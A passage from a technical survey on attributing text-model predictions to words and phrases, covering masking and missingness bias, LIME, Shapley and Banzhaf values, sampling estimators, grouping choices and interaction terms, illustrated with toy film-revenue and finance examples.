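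The size of the problem depends on how much text is removed. In Pham and colleagues' experiments, deleting one word reduced a classifier's accuracy by 1 to 5 percentage points, and deleting about half the words reduced it by 16 to 26. Much of the larger drop must come from lost information, but not necessarily all of it. With that many words missing, filling the gaps with BERT's guesses led to slightly better attributions, at least in tests that retrain the classifier.

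Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, argue that people expect an attribution to reflect what the model has learned from data about a word as evidence. On inputs unlike any in the training data, the output depends more on other things, such as the random initial weights, the order of the training examples, and the model's prior, meaning the tendencies that come from its design and settings. Borrowing a term from Jacovi and Goldberg, they call such attributions "socially misaligned". They think the usual statement of the problem, that one can't tell whether an unfamiliar input or the loss of information caused a drop in performance, is too weak. For a given trained model, they say, there is no ambiguity, because the words changed and the output changed with them.

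Their example is a classifier trained on single words from a sentiment dictionary. If a mask token replaces the word, every attribution is f(word) − f(mask), and no training example constrains f(mask). Suppose two training runs of a regression model agree on every word in the dictionary, but f(mask) is 4 in one and 6 in the other. A word that both models rate at 5 then has an effect of +1 in the first and −1 in the second.

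Hase and colleagues compared five replacements: blocking attention, the mask token, deletion, the zero vector and marginalization. They trained BERT and a similar model, RoBERTa, with ten random seeds each on SST-2 (sentences from film reviews) and SNLI (deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither). They then replaced 20, 50 or 80 percent of the tokens at random and used the remaining accuracy as a sign of how familiar the altered texts were to the model. Blocking attention and the mask token did best. With BERT on film reviews, zero vectors were up to 10.5 points worse than the mask token, and marginalization was regularly more than 10 points behind the best method.

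The mask token did well, although Kim and colleagues had left it out of their comparison because they expected it to cause obvious problems. The poor result for marginalization is harder to interpret. If BERT rewrites half of a review, the new text may be fluent but express a different opinion, and a classifier that labels the new text correctly will then be marked wrong against the original label. Accuracy doesn't distinguish this from an error caused by strange input.

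Hase and colleagues propose making altered texts familiar to the model through counterfactual training, which adds a second copy of each training text with the same label but with 50 to 95 percent of the tokens replaced at random. This lowered accuracy on ordinary texts by 0.7 points, averaged over six datasets. It raised accuracy on altered texts by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between replacements almost disappeared. They recommend blocked attention, mask tokens or deletion with counterfactual training, and blocked attention or mask tokens for models trained without it. However, counterfactual training produces a different model, so it is of little help for examining a reward model that is already in use.

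The six datasets were SNLI, SST-2 and four with longer documents (BoolQ, FEVER, MultiRC and Evidence Inference). Hase and colleagues also searched directly for the set of words with the best sufficiency or comprehensiveness on these datasets, usually limiting the search to 1,000 passes through the model. Their parallel local search starts from ten random sets, tries small changes to each, and keeps a change only if the score improves. It was the only method that consistently did better than trying sets at random. Its largest leads over the second-best method were 5.4 points in sufficiency and 17 points in comprehensiveness.

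Hase and colleagues scored the search with the same measure it optimizes, so these gains show that it optimizes well but don't establish that its results are faithful. The search also returns a set of words without estimating a separate effect for each. In ordinary models, part of what it finds may come from unfamiliar inputs. On BoolQ, random search reached a comprehensiveness of 55.8 points on ordinary models but only 31.6 after counterfactual training. Hase and colleagues explain that it is easier to push a model's confidence to an extreme with inputs it was not trained on. These results date from 2021 and concern models that are small by current standards, so their ranking of replacements may not hold for today's language models.

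### Missingness bias

Gaps in the input can push predictions in a consistent direction, and this effect can be measured. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, named it missingness bias and demonstrated it on images. When they blacked out random patches of photographs, a standard image classifier began to favor a few unrelated classes, such as "crossword puzzle" and "maze", which look like the pattern of black squares. A transformer that left out the missing patches showed no such shift. Training the standard classifier on partly blacked-out images also reduced this bias.

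Jain and colleagues remark that words, unlike parts of an image, are easy to remove. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, found that language models are not immune. They measure the bias by comparing how often a model chooses each class on altered inputs (p′) and on the originals (p):

bias = Σ_c p′_c · log(p′_c / p_c)

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of frequencies are equal. If a model chooses each of four answers a quarter of the time, and masking makes it choose one of them half the time and each of the other three a sixth of the time, the bias is 0.14 with natural logarithms.

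Sridhar and colleagues correct the bias in the model's outputs, whereas other researchers had retrained the model or changed its design. Their method, MCal, replaces the model's raw class scores z for an altered input with Wz + b. They choose the matrix W and the vector b so that the corrected scores predict the class the model chose for the unaltered input. With four classes there are only 20 numbers to fit, and the fitting problem is convex, so any local optimum is also a global one. They recommend a separate correction for each masking rate, because the bias varies with how much of the input is missing.

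The text experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model with 8 billion weights, on two sets of multiple-choice medical questions, with between 0 and 90 percent of the words replaced by the string "UNKWORDS".

| Treatment | Bias on MedQA | Bias on MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.161 | 0.189 |
| deleting the words instead | 0.150 | 0.259 |
| blocking attention instead | 0.027 | 0.140 |
| retraining on masked questions | 0.170 | 0.152 |
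| MCal | 0.001 | 0.009 |

Deleting the words barely helped on one dataset and made the bias worse on the other, so deletion is not necessarily neutral. MCal did far better than retraining, but the comparison was uneven because MCal used a separate correction for each masking rate, while the retrained model was trained at an average rate of one half and then used at all rates. Sridhar and colleagues report in an appendix that a single MCal correction for all rates typically does worse than retraining.

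The measure is also limited because it uses only overall frequencies. A model that answered masked questions at random, in the right proportions, would have a bias of zero. Sridhar and colleagues checked that accuracy held up on MedQA after the correction, but they scored the quality of the resulting attributions only on brain scans. For text, they offer one worked example.

### A counterpart for regression

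A regression model has no classes, but a similar measure is easy to derive. What follows is a derivation, not a published result. Let x be a text and x_r the same text with a random fraction r of its words masked. The bias at rate r is the shift in the mean prediction over a collection of documents:

B(r) = mean of f(x_r) − mean of f(x)

If a regression model is ideal under squared error, masking words doesn't change its mean forecast, provided that the choice of words to mask ignores their content. The best prediction from the remaining words is the average outcome of all texts that share those words, and the mean of these averages is the overall mean, however many words are masked. Masking only draws the individual forecasts closer together. If the mean forecast is $20 million for full reviews and $12 million when half the words are masked, lost information alone can't explain the fall.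 The frequencies of a classifier's predicted classes have no such guarantee. If 60 percent of reviews are positive, an ideal classifier that sees only masks will label every review positive, so its frequencies shift although nothing is wrong with it.

For regression, the equivalent of MCal replaces each prediction f for a masked text with a·f + b. Fitting a and b by least squares to the model's predictions for the full texts makes the mean shift exactly zero on those texts. The slope a is positive if masked and full predictions tend to rise together.

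Let φᵢ = f(N) − f(N∖{i}) be the effect of phrase i before the correction. The full text needs no correction, so the corrected effect is

φ′ᵢ = f(N) − [a · f(N∖{i}) + b] = a · φᵢ + (1 − a) · f(N) − b

The correction multiplies every effect in the document by a and then shifts them all by the same amount. Suppose the prediction for the full text is 10, three phrases have effects of 3, 1.5 and 1, and the fit gives a = 0.9 and b = 2.2. The corrected effects are 1.5, 0.15 and −0.3. The correction halves the first effect and changes the sign of the last, but it keeps the effects in the same order, as it does whenever a is positive.

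The correction can change the order of phrases if they have different lengths and get different corrections, or if they come from different documents, since the shift depends on f(N). Within one document and at one masking rate, it can't fix the ranking. If a missing verb disturbs the model more than a missing adverb does, the verb will still rank too high. The correction matters most in short texts, because masking one word hides 10 percent of a ten-word reply but only about 0.04 percent of an average film's reviews.

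### New content or an unnatural gap

A removed phrase can be replaced with sampled words, a neutral phrase or a rewrite by a language model. Researchers now use such rewrites to probe reward models. All three kinds of replacement keep the text similar to the regression model's training data, but they also add content of their own. If "brilliant" replaces "disappointing", the change in the prediction reflects both words, and their effects can't be separated using that pair of texts alone. Averaging over many replacements makes the result less dependent on any one of them, but it then depends on the language model that proposed them.

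Zeros, mask tokens and blocked attention add no content, but they produce text that nobody would write, and the model's response to it may have little to do with what it learned about the missing phrase. Counterfactual training and calibration both reduce this problem, but counterfactual training produces a different model, and calibration can't change the order of the effects. An easy precaution is to measure an important effect with one replacement of each kind. If "this series" raises a forecast by $14 million against a mask token and by $12 million against "this film", the effect's sign and rough size probably don't depend on the replacement. If the two signs differ, a single number for the phrase would be misleading.

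## How is a phrase's effect averaged over many altered versions of a text?

Single removal can miss a phrase's effect when another phrase substitutes for it, as "sequel" did for "flick" in the toy review with a single filter. One way to avoid this is to measure the phrase's effect in many altered versions of the text, some with its substitutes and some without, and average the results.

With two phrases, the toy network has only four versions to consider.

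| Phrases present | Forecast above $10 million ($ million) |
|---|---|
| neither | 1.0 |
| flick | 1.4 |
| sequel | 2.0 |
| both | 2.0 |

"Sequel" adds $1.0 million to the prediction for a review without "flick" and $0.6 million for a review with it. "Flick" adds $0.4 million without "sequel" and nothing with it. Single removal gives $0.6 million for "sequel" and zero for "flick" because it measures each phrase only while the other is present. Averaging methods also use the effects measured while the other phrase is absent, and they differ mainly in how much weight they give to each version of the text.

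### LIME

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, fits a linear model to a complex model's outputs on altered copies of one text. The linear model is a surrogate, and its coefficients are the attributions. Mardaoui and Garreau (2021), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, describe the default procedure:

1. List the d distinct words in the text.
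2. Draw a number s from 1 to d, all equally likely. Pick s of the words at random and delete every occurrence of each.
3. Run the model on what remains and record the output.
4. Give this sample a weight that gets smaller as s gets larger.
5. After 5,000 samples, fit a linear model by weighted ridge regression. It has one input per distinct word, equal to 1 if the word is still in the text and 0 if not.

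The weight is exp(−(1 − √(1 − s/d))² / 2ν²), where the bandwidth ν is 0.25 by default. A sample missing a tenth of the distinct words gets a weight of 0.98, one missing half gets 0.50, and one missing nine tenths gets 0.02.

People mostly use LIME on classifiers, but its surrogate model always predicts a number. For a classifier, that number is the probability of one class, so LIME already treats the output as a regression target. The algorithm works unchanged when the number is a revenue forecast or a reward.

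Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the bandwidth, and the choice can reverse a result. In one of their examples, the coefficient of "came" is negative at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2. They also prove that LIME's coefficients converge to fixed values as the number of samples grows. However, the number of samples their proof requires grows with the ninth power of d, and at the default bandwidth it includes a factor of e¹⁶⁰, a 70-digit number. The proof therefore doesn't establish that 5,000 samples are enough.

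Deleting every occurrence of a word ensures that no remaining copy hides its effect. But it also gives all the copies a single coefficient, even if the word matters in one sentence and not in another. The LIME software has an alternative setting that treats each position separately and replaces missing words with "UNKWORDZ". According to its documentation, this setting is only for models that use word order "in some way", which include transformers and convolutional networks like Bitvai and Cohn's.

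### Shapley values

LIME's sampling scheme and weights are heuristics. The Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a team's payoff among its members, follows from a short list of requirements. Applied to a text, it starts with all the phrases missing and adds them back one at a time in a random order. A phrase's Shapley value is the average change in the prediction when its turn comes, over all possible orders:

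φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of phrases that excludes phrase i. Here n is the total number of phrases, and |S| is the number in S. The first bracket is the fraction of all orderings of the phrases in which exactly those in S come before i.

In the toy review, "sequel" adds 1.0 in the half of the orders where it comes first and 0.6 in the half where it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.8. "Flick" adds 0.4 when it comes first and 0 when it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.2. The two values sum to 1.0, which is how much the forecast falls when both words are removed, whereas the effects of removing each word alone sum to only 0.6.

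Chen and Guo (2026), in *Shapley in Context*, list the four requirements, or axioms, that only the Shapley value satisfies:

- Completeness: the attributions sum to f(N) − f(∅), where ∅ means that no phrase is present.
- Symmetry: two phrases that add the same amount to every selection get the same attribution.
- Dummy: a phrase that never changes the prediction gets zero.
- Linearity: if a model is the sum of two others, its attributions are the sums of theirs.

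These axioms don't specify how to fill the gaps, so the value is unique only once someone has chosen a replacement. Chen and Guo replace each phrase with a neutral one. They use FinBERT, a version of BERT adapted to finance, and turn its output into a sentiment score between −1 and 1. A statement containing the phrases "strong", "earnings" and "for this quarter" scores 0.94. The neutral version, "The company reported financial statement for this year", scores −0.04. The Shapley values are 0.95 for "strong", 0.05 for "earnings" and −0.02 for "for this quarter", which add up to the 0.98 difference between the two scores. The 0.05 is the effect of "earnings" relative to "financial statement", so it would change with a different neutral phrase.

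Chen and Guo prove that if a phrase never lowers the prediction relative to its replacement, whatever the other phrases are, its Shapley value can't be negative. The reverse doesn't hold, since a positive average can include contexts where the phrase lowers the prediction.

Many of those contexts are only fragments of the text. The formula gives equal total weight to every size of S, from no other phrases to all of them. In a text of ten phrases, half the weight in each Shapley value goes to versions that lack at least five of the other nine. The out-of-distribution problem is therefore worse here than for single removal, which removes only one phrase.

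### Banzhaf values and equal weights

The Banzhaf value also averages a phrase's effect over all selections of the other phrases, but gives every selection the same weight:

ψᵢ = (1 / 2ⁿ⁻¹) · Σ_S [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

With only two phrases, the Banzhaf value always equals the Shapley value, so the toy review again gives 0.8 and 0.2. With more phrases, the two values can differ. Suppose a review contains "sequel" three times and each copy scores 2.0. A copy adds $1.0 million if neither of the others is present, and otherwise nothing. By symmetry and completeness, each copy has a Shapley value of a third. Only one of the four selections of the other two copies is empty, so each Banzhaf value is 0.25, and the three sum to 0.75. With ten copies, each Shapley value is 0.1 and each Banzhaf value is about 0.002. In a repetitive text, Banzhaf values have the same problem as single removal, because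 some substitute is almost always present.

Covert and colleagues prove that Banzhaf values are also the coefficients of an ordinary least-squares fit to all 2ⁿ versions of the text, with equal weights. In the toy review, every combination of the two words occurs once, so the inputs are uncorrelated. Each coefficient is therefore the average forecast with the word minus the average without it, which is the word's Banzhaf value. For "sequel" that is 2.0 − 1.2 = 0.8, and for "flick" it is 1.7 − 1.5 = 0.2. With an intercept of 1.1, this surrogate predicts 1.1, 1.3, 1.9 and 2.1 for the four versions in the table, each 0.1 away from the model's actual forecast.

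A different set of weights yields Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, give the weight for a version with the phrases in S as

π(S) = (n − 1) / [ C(n, |S|) · |S| · (n − |S|) ]

where C(n, |S|) is the number of selections of that size. In a text of ten phrases, a version with one phrase missing, or with only one left, weighs 70 times as much as a version with five. The weight is infinite for the full text and the empty one, which means that the surrogate must match both exactly.

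For the toy review, this forces the intercept to be 1.0 and the two coefficients to sum to 1.0. No additive model that meets these constraints can also predict 2.0 for "sequel" alone and 1.4 for "flick" alone, as the surrogate should. The best compromise has coefficients of 0.8 for "sequel" and 0.2 for "flick", and it misses each of those two predictions by 0.2. Lundberg and Lee point out that LIME's weights do not produce Shapley values in general, so LIME's coefficients need not add up to the total change in the prediction.

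### Sampling and KernelSHAP

All of these definitions call for 2ⁿ runs of the model, so in practice everyone works from a sample.

The direct approach draws a few random orders of the phrases, adds the phrases one by one in each order, and averages the change in output that each phrase causes. For n phrases, each order takes about n runs and yields one measurement per phrase. Lundberg and Lee's KernelSHAP instead runs the model on random selections of phrases and fits the weighted linear surrogate to the results, so every run contributes to the estimate for every phrase. *Kernel Banzhaf* (2024) applies the same idea to Banzhaf values.

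Both kinds of estimate depend on which versions are sampled, because the effects of some phrases depend on one another. For example, "flick" looks valuable if "sequel" is missing from most of the sampled versions, and useless if "sequel" is present in most of them. If the model were additive, the choice of versions wouldn't matter. *Shapley Values* (2025) notes that KernelSHAP is exact for an additive model once there are enough different samples to determine the coefficients.

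A simple improvement is to run each selection together with its complement, the version that keeps exactly the phrases the selection dropped. In the toy review, the forecast with both words exceeds the forecast with neither by 1.0, and the forecast with only "sequel" exceeds the forecast with only "flick" by 0.6. The average of these two differences, 0.8, is the Shapley value of "sequel", and half the gap between them, 0.2, is the Shapley value of "flick". Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, prove that this works in general, because Shapley values depend only on the differences between complementary versions. Whatever the paired forecasts have in common cancels out, so it adds no noise. Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026), in *PolySHAP*, prove that KernelSHAP with paired samples gives exactly the same estimates as a more elaborate surrogate with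 a term for every pair of phrases. If phrases interact only in pairs, the estimates are exact once the sample is large enough to fit that surrogate.

### Why repeated runs disagree

Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*, measured how much KernelSHAP's results change when only the random seed changes. They ran KernelSHAP five times on a BERT classifier's prediction for each of 500 Yelp reviews and compared the resulting token rankings. In the table, a rank correlation of 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones.

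| Method | Rank correlation between runs | Shared tokens in the top five | Seconds per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, 25 samples | 0.04 | 0.4 | 2 |
| KernelSHAP, 200 samples | 0.16 | 1.1 | 3 |
| KernelSHAP, 2,000 samples | 0.37 | 2.5 | 33 |
| KernelSHAP, 8,000 samples | 0.63 | 3.7 | 123 |
| 25 random orders | 0.84 | 3.4 | 184 |

According to Yang and colleagues, researchers typically use sample sizes of 25, 200 and 2,000. With 200 samples, two runs share about one of their top five tokens. The rank correlation may exaggerate this instability because it counts the order of the many tokens that barely matter, but the top-five overlap doesn't have this weakness. Stability also fell as texts got longer, and had already dropped noticeably at 20 tokens. Yang and colleagues suggest that a few tokens or short phrases have large effects on the label, and that a sample is less likely to include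 the combinations that reveal them when the text is longer.

They also warn against judging stability by the average squared difference between two runs, because scores can be close together and still come in a different order. With 25 samples, this difference rounded to zero, although the rankings were almost unrelated.

Their own solution is to train a second BERT model to predict the attributions directly from the text, using 5,000 examples with carefully estimated Shapley values. This model takes less than a twentieth of a second per text and always gives the same answer for the same text. But it only predicts what the removals would show, and it can make the same error every time.

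Better estimators have appeared since. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues compared eleven on eight datasets, one of which used a small language model, DistilBERT, and divided each text into 14 removable parts. On that dataset, with 1,440 model runs per text, the root mean squared error was about 0.025 for random orders, 0.009 for an improved version of KernelSHAP and 0.007 for their own method, OddSHAP. OddSHAP ranked first on average over all eight datasets, but an earlier method, RegressionMSR, did slightly better on this one. The 1,440 runs covered about 9 percent of the 16,384 possible versions of a 14-part text. For a text of several hundred words, any feasible sample would cover only a negligible share of the versions.

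A language model that writes out a grade adds another source of noise, because it may give the same text different grades on different runs. *llmSHAP* (2025) points out that some of the Shapley axioms can then fail. For example, a phrase that has no effect can get a non-zero attribution because the two runs being compared came out differently. Storing the first result for each version and reusing it makes the calculation consistent, but that result is still random. Averaging several runs per version reduces the randomness but takes several times as much computation. Regression networks and reward models with a numerical output layer normally avoid this problem.

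### Choosing the units

The number of runs depends on n, so dividing the text into fewer pieces is the most efficient way to get stable estimates. The pieces may be words, n-grams or sentences, but they should not overlap. Otherwise some selections are contradictory, such as one that removes "Hong Kong" and keeps "Hong".

The choice of pieces also changes the attributions, even for pieces that stay the same. Suppose the toy review also contains "franchise", which scores 2.0, as "sequel" does. The table gives attributions in millions of dollars.

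| Method | sequel | flick | franchise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single removal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley, three separate words | 0.43 | 0.13 | 0.43 |
| Shapley, "sequel" and "flick" as one unit | 0.50 (together) | – | 0.50 |
| Hierarchy that splits the unit afterwards | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

Joining "sequel" and "flick" into one unit lowers their combined share from 0.57 to 0.50 and raises that of "franchise" from 0.43 to 0.50, although the network and the review are the same in every row. The shares change because "franchise" now splits the credit with one other unit instead of two. A phrase's Shapley value is therefore meaningful only alongside the list of units that shared the credit.

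A hierarchy (last row) divides the credit between large groups first and then divides each group's share among its members. The results are called Owen values in game theory. PartitionSHAP, part of the SHAP software library, uses this method. According to the library's documentation, the number of model runs needed for an exact result grows with the square of the number of features if the hierarchy is balanced, whereas KernelSHAP's grows exponentially. Unless the model is linear, the grouping affects the result, even if it was chosen only to save computation.

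In *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024) use linguistic units instead. Their framework, MExGen, scores whole sentences first and then splits only the most important ones into phrases or words. This keeps the number of units small, but it can miss phrases whose effects cancel out. If a sentence contains one phrase that raises the prediction by two points and another that lowers it by two, the sentence scores about zero and MExGen may never split it.

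MExGen also limits the sampling. One of its methods, C-LIME, uses samples in proportion to the number of units, such as ten per unit, and removes only a few units at a time, which keeps the altered texts close to the original. Another, L-SHAP, averages only over the removal of nearby units. Like Poerner and colleagues' removal of short runs, it would still assign "flick" no effect if "sequel" were far away in the text.

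Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested these methods on models that summarize articles and answer questions, after converting the models' text outputs to numbers. They removed the highest-ranked units, up to 20 percent of the tokens, and scored how much the output changed, with higher scores being better.

| Data and model | PartitionSHAP | Single removal, MExGen's units | L-SHAP | C-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
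| XSUM, DistilBart | 10.7 | 14.1 | 14.7 | 14.7 |
| XSUM, Flan-UL2 | 20.0 | 18.4 | 21.2 | 21.3 |
| CNN/Daily Mail, DistilBart | 9.7 | 13.2 | 14.7 | 13.5 |
| CNN/Daily Mail, Flan-UL2 | 30.7 | 28.3 | 30.8 | 31.7 |
| SQuAD, Flan-T5-Large | 59.4 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 61.2 |

In three of the five rows, single removal with MExGen's units beat PartitionSHAP and came close to the averaging methods. On DistilBart, most of MExGen's lead over PartitionSHAP seems to come from the choice of units rather than averaging. On Flan-UL2, a much larger model, averaging made a clear difference. In a survey of 88 machine learning practitioners, participants judged C-LIME more faithful than L-SHAP but had no significant preference between sentence-level scores and the finer mixture.

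*CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) lets the user start from words, sentences or paragraphs and mark out any phrase as a separate group, then runs KernelSHAP on the groups. In the paper's example, GPT-4o-mini correctly advises against a restaurant whose only dish is steak tartare for a customer who won't eat raw meat. When whole sentences were scored, the two relevant ones received high scores. The user then separated phrases such as "specialize in steak tartare" and "signature and only dish", which also received high scores, and the tool's fidelity measure rose from 0.77 to 0.96.

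Boyle and colleagues conclude that the model followed the correct reasoning, but the scores show only that its answer depended on these phrases. This would also be true of a model that reacted to each phrase separately without connecting them. The fidelity measure is also partly circular, as Boyle and colleagues acknowledge, because it removes groups in order of their scores.

In the first stage of the CafGa user study, ten people, six with machine learning experience, used CafGa to make explanations for five kinds of task. The experienced users rated its ease of use 5.0 out of 7 and the novices rated it 3.0, though both groups found it helpful for understanding the model. In the second stage, four experts looked at ten sets of three explanations and picked the most helpful in each. They chose the explanation made by a person 64 percent of the time, MExGen's 28 percent and PartitionSHAP's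 8 percent. These percentages come from only about 40 choices, and they measure plausibility rather than faithfulness.

### Searching for a minimal set

Another response to redundancy is to look for a set of words that matters jointly, without dividing the credit among them. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023), in *Faithful and Robust Local Interpretability for Textual Predictions*, do this with a method called FRED, which they designed for regression as well as classification. FRED creates about 3,000 altered texts by replacing each word with probability one half. The replacement is either a mask token or a random word with the same part of speech and, where possible, the opposite sentiment. For any set of words c, FRED then computes

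Δ(c) = average prediction over all samples − average over samples in which every word in c is gone

and returns the smallest set for which Δ(c) is at least 15 percent of the average prediction.

With mask tokens, the four versions of the original toy review are equally likely and the average forecast is $11.6 million. The average is $11.2 million without "sequel", $11.5 million without "flick" and $11.0 million without both, so the drops are 0.4, 0.1 and 0.6. The first two drops are exactly half the Banzhaf values, and this holds for any model because the overall average lies halfway between the average with a word and the average without it. FRED's scores for single words are therefore proportional to Banzhaf values and have the same weakness in repetitive texts.

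No set in the toy review reaches the default threshold, which is 15 percent of $11.6 million, or $1.74 million. With a fixed threshold of $0.5 million, the selected set would be "sequel" and "flick." A fixed threshold is the only sensible choice for reward models. Their zero point is arbitrary, so the average reward can be negative. A percentage threshold would then be negative too, and even a word with no effect would meet it.

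Lopardo and colleagues drew 3,000 samples so that, for any set of up to ten words, there is a 95 percent chance that at least one sample lacks them all. For a given set of ten words, all ten are missing from an average of one in 1,024 samples, or about three of the 3,000. FRED's estimates for large sets are extremely noisy because they average over so few samples.

The experiments all used classifiers, and FRED's sets usually had slightly higher comprehensiveness than LIME's. For RoBERTa on restaurant reviews, the scores were 0.548 and 0.528, with sets of the same size. On longer film reviews they were 0.249 and 0.219, but FRED removed 6.9 percent of the text and LIME 3.8 percent, so the gain may come from removing more words. FRED was also less repeatable in some cases. For DistilBERT on film reviews, the overlap between sets from repeated runs (the number of words in both sets divided by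 the number in at least one) was 0.60, compared with 0.90 for LIME. SHAP scored 1.0 there, probably because the library's default method for text is PartitionSHAP, which follows a fixed hierarchy, but its comprehensiveness was lower than FRED's or LIME's.

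## How can the joint effect of several words be separated from their individual effects?

A Shapley value mixes what a phrase contributes by itself with what it contributes alongside other phrases. In the toy review, the $0.8 million credited to "sequel" averages an effect of $1.0 million without "flick" and one of $0.6 million with it. The change from one effect to the other is the interaction of the two words. For any phrases a and b,

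I(a, b) = f(ab) − f(a) − f(b) + f(neither)

where f(ab) is the prediction with both phrases present and f(a) the prediction with only a. For "sequel" and "flick", this is 2.0 − 2.0 − 1.4 + 1.0 = −0.4. Separately the words add $1.0 million and $0.4 million, but together they add only $1.0 million. A negative interaction between two phrases that both raise the prediction means that they are redundant. If both phrases lower the prediction, redundancy gives a positive interaction, because the second complaint costs less than it would have cost alone.

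In an additive model, every interaction is zero. In the toy network for "scary" and "for children", the whole effect of −$4 million is interaction, because neither phrase changes the forecast without the other.

With only two phrases, a phrase's Shapley value is its effect when the other is absent plus half the interaction. For "sequel", that is 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8.

### Worked examples from finance

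Chen and Guo ran a general-purpose language classifier, BART-Large-MNLI, on a one-sentence description of the lending company Upstart as "a leading AI lending marketplace". The classifier gave six industry sectors probabilities that sum to 1. The table shows the probabilities for two of those sectors, with "AI" and "lending" deleted or kept.

| Words present | Finance | Technology |
|---|---|---|
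| neither | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| AI | 0.03 | 0.82 |
| lending | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| both | 0.33 | 0.56 |

For finance, the Shapley values are −0.31 for "AI" and 0.48 for "lending". The interaction, calculated from the four scores, is 0.33 − 0.82 − 0.03 + 0.16 = −0.36. "Lending" raises the finance score by 0.66 without "AI" but by only 0.30 with it, so "AI" cancels more than half of its effect. Because the two words have opposite effects on the score, this interaction isn't redundancy. For technology, the interaction is only −0.07, and the Shapley values of 0.55 and −0.22 are close to the effect of each word alone.

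These are classifier scores treated as real numbers, but they can't go below 0 or above 1, which limits how much a word can change them. Without "lending", the finance score is 0.16, so "AI" can't lower it by more than that. On the log-odds scale, which has no limits, "AI" subtracts about 1.8 without "lending" and 2.2 with it. The interaction is then about −0.4, less than a quarter of the effect of "AI" alone, whereas on the probability scale the interaction was nearly three times the effect of "AI" alone.

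In regression models, the interaction between two words also depends on the output scale, so it is meaningful only when that scale is stated. Suppose that "sequel" multiplies a $10 million forecast by 1.5 and "franchise" multiplies it by 1.2. The forecast is then $15 million with "sequel" alone, $12 million with "franchise" alone and $18 million with both. The two words together add $1 million more than the sum of their separate effects, and this difference is the interaction. If the model predicts the logarithm of revenue instead, the interaction is zero.

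A word's Shapley value can also change when a neighboring word changes. FinBERT scored the sentiment of Chen and Guo's statement about "strong earnings", and "earnings" received a Shapley value of 0.05. When "stable" replaced "strong", the statement's score fell only from 0.94 to 0.87, but the value of "earnings" rose to 0.34. Chen and Guo explain that "stable" is vague until the reader knows what is stable. The rise may also be partly due to FinBERT's maximum score of 1, because "strong" leaves little room for "earnings" to raise the score further. In an additive model, "earnings" would have received the same value both times.

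The name of the company had a similar effect. In two otherwise matching statements about stable earnings, "earnings" received 0.36 for Amazon and 0.61 for Coca-Cola. Chen and Guo suggest that investors value steadiness in a mature business and want growth from a technology company. The two sentences show that FinBERT's response to "earnings" depends on the name, but they can't establish that it learned these investor preferences.

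A low Shapley value can mean that a phrase has little effect or that its effect depends on other phrases. BART-Large-MNLI gave a hedge fund a 64 percent probability of being in technology and only 14 percent of being in finance, apparently because its description mentioned artificial intelligence. "Quantitative investment management" had a Shapley value of only 0.11 toward finance, and Chen and Guo conclude that the model is relatively insensitive to some financial terms. But an average of 0.11 is also compatible with an effect of about 0.2 when the phrase about artificial intelligence is absent and none when it is present. Deleting that phrase and testing the financial one again would distinguish between these explanations.

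### Larger sets

The same subtraction extends to any set of phrases. For a set T,

a(T) = Σ_L (−1)^(|T| − |L|) · f(L)

where L runs over all subsets of T, including the empty one. This is the Möbius transform, and game theorists call its terms Harsanyi dividends. For a single phrase, a(T) is its effect in an otherwise empty text. For a pair, it is the interaction defined above. For a triple, it is what remains after subtracting all the single and pairwise terms. Adding up the terms for every subset of S gives back f(S) exactly, for any model.

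With "franchise" added to the toy review, scoring 2.0 like "sequel", the terms in millions of dollars are:

| Set | Term |
|---|---|
| no phrase | 1.0 |
| sequel | 1.0 |
| flick | 0.4 |
| franchise | 1.0 |
| sequel, flick | −0.4 |
| sequel, franchise | −1.0 |
| flick, franchise | −0.4 |
| all three | 0.4 |

The terms sum to 2.0, the amount by which the full forecast exceeds $10 million. The three pairwise terms subtract too much for the overlap, and the last term adds the excess back.

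The Shapley value divides each term equally among the phrases in it, so "sequel" gets 1.0 − 0.4/2 − 1.0/2 + 0.4/3 = 0.43. Single removal assigns a phrase the full value of every term that contains it, which gives "sequel" 1.0 − 0.4 − 1.0 + 0.4 = 0.

When a phrase raises the forecast in one document and lowers it in another, as "13-year" did in Bitvai and Cohn's film reviews, the difference must come from terms the phrase shares with other words, because the term for the phrase by itself is the same in both documents. A change in size alone is weaker evidence of an interaction, since a model can produce one by adding up separate word effects and passing the total through an increasing function, such as an exponential. Such a model can't reverse the sign of an effect, so a change of sign proves that the words interact, whichever increasing function the model uses.

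It doesn't name the partner. In a review of 2,605 words, the partner could be any of the 2,604 others or any combination of them. To test a candidate j for phrase i, one can compute the interaction within the full text:

f(N) − f(N∖{i}) − f(N∖{j}) + f(N∖{i, j})

Each candidate takes two more runs, so testing all the other words takes about 5,200 runs. The test still misses a partner that has a copy elsewhere in the review, for the same reason that single removal does.

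### Indices that stop at pairs

A full decomposition of a text with n words has 2ⁿ terms, which is too many to compute for a long text and too many to read even for a short one. An interaction index reports terms only for sets of words up to a chosen size, usually pairs. Researchers disagree about how to divide the effects of larger sets among the reported terms.

Suppose that "functional", "at" and "best" together lower a prediction by 3 points, but no smaller subset of them changes it. The published formulas give the following values.

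| Index | Each word | Each pair | Sum of all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | −1.00 | −1.50 | −7.50 |
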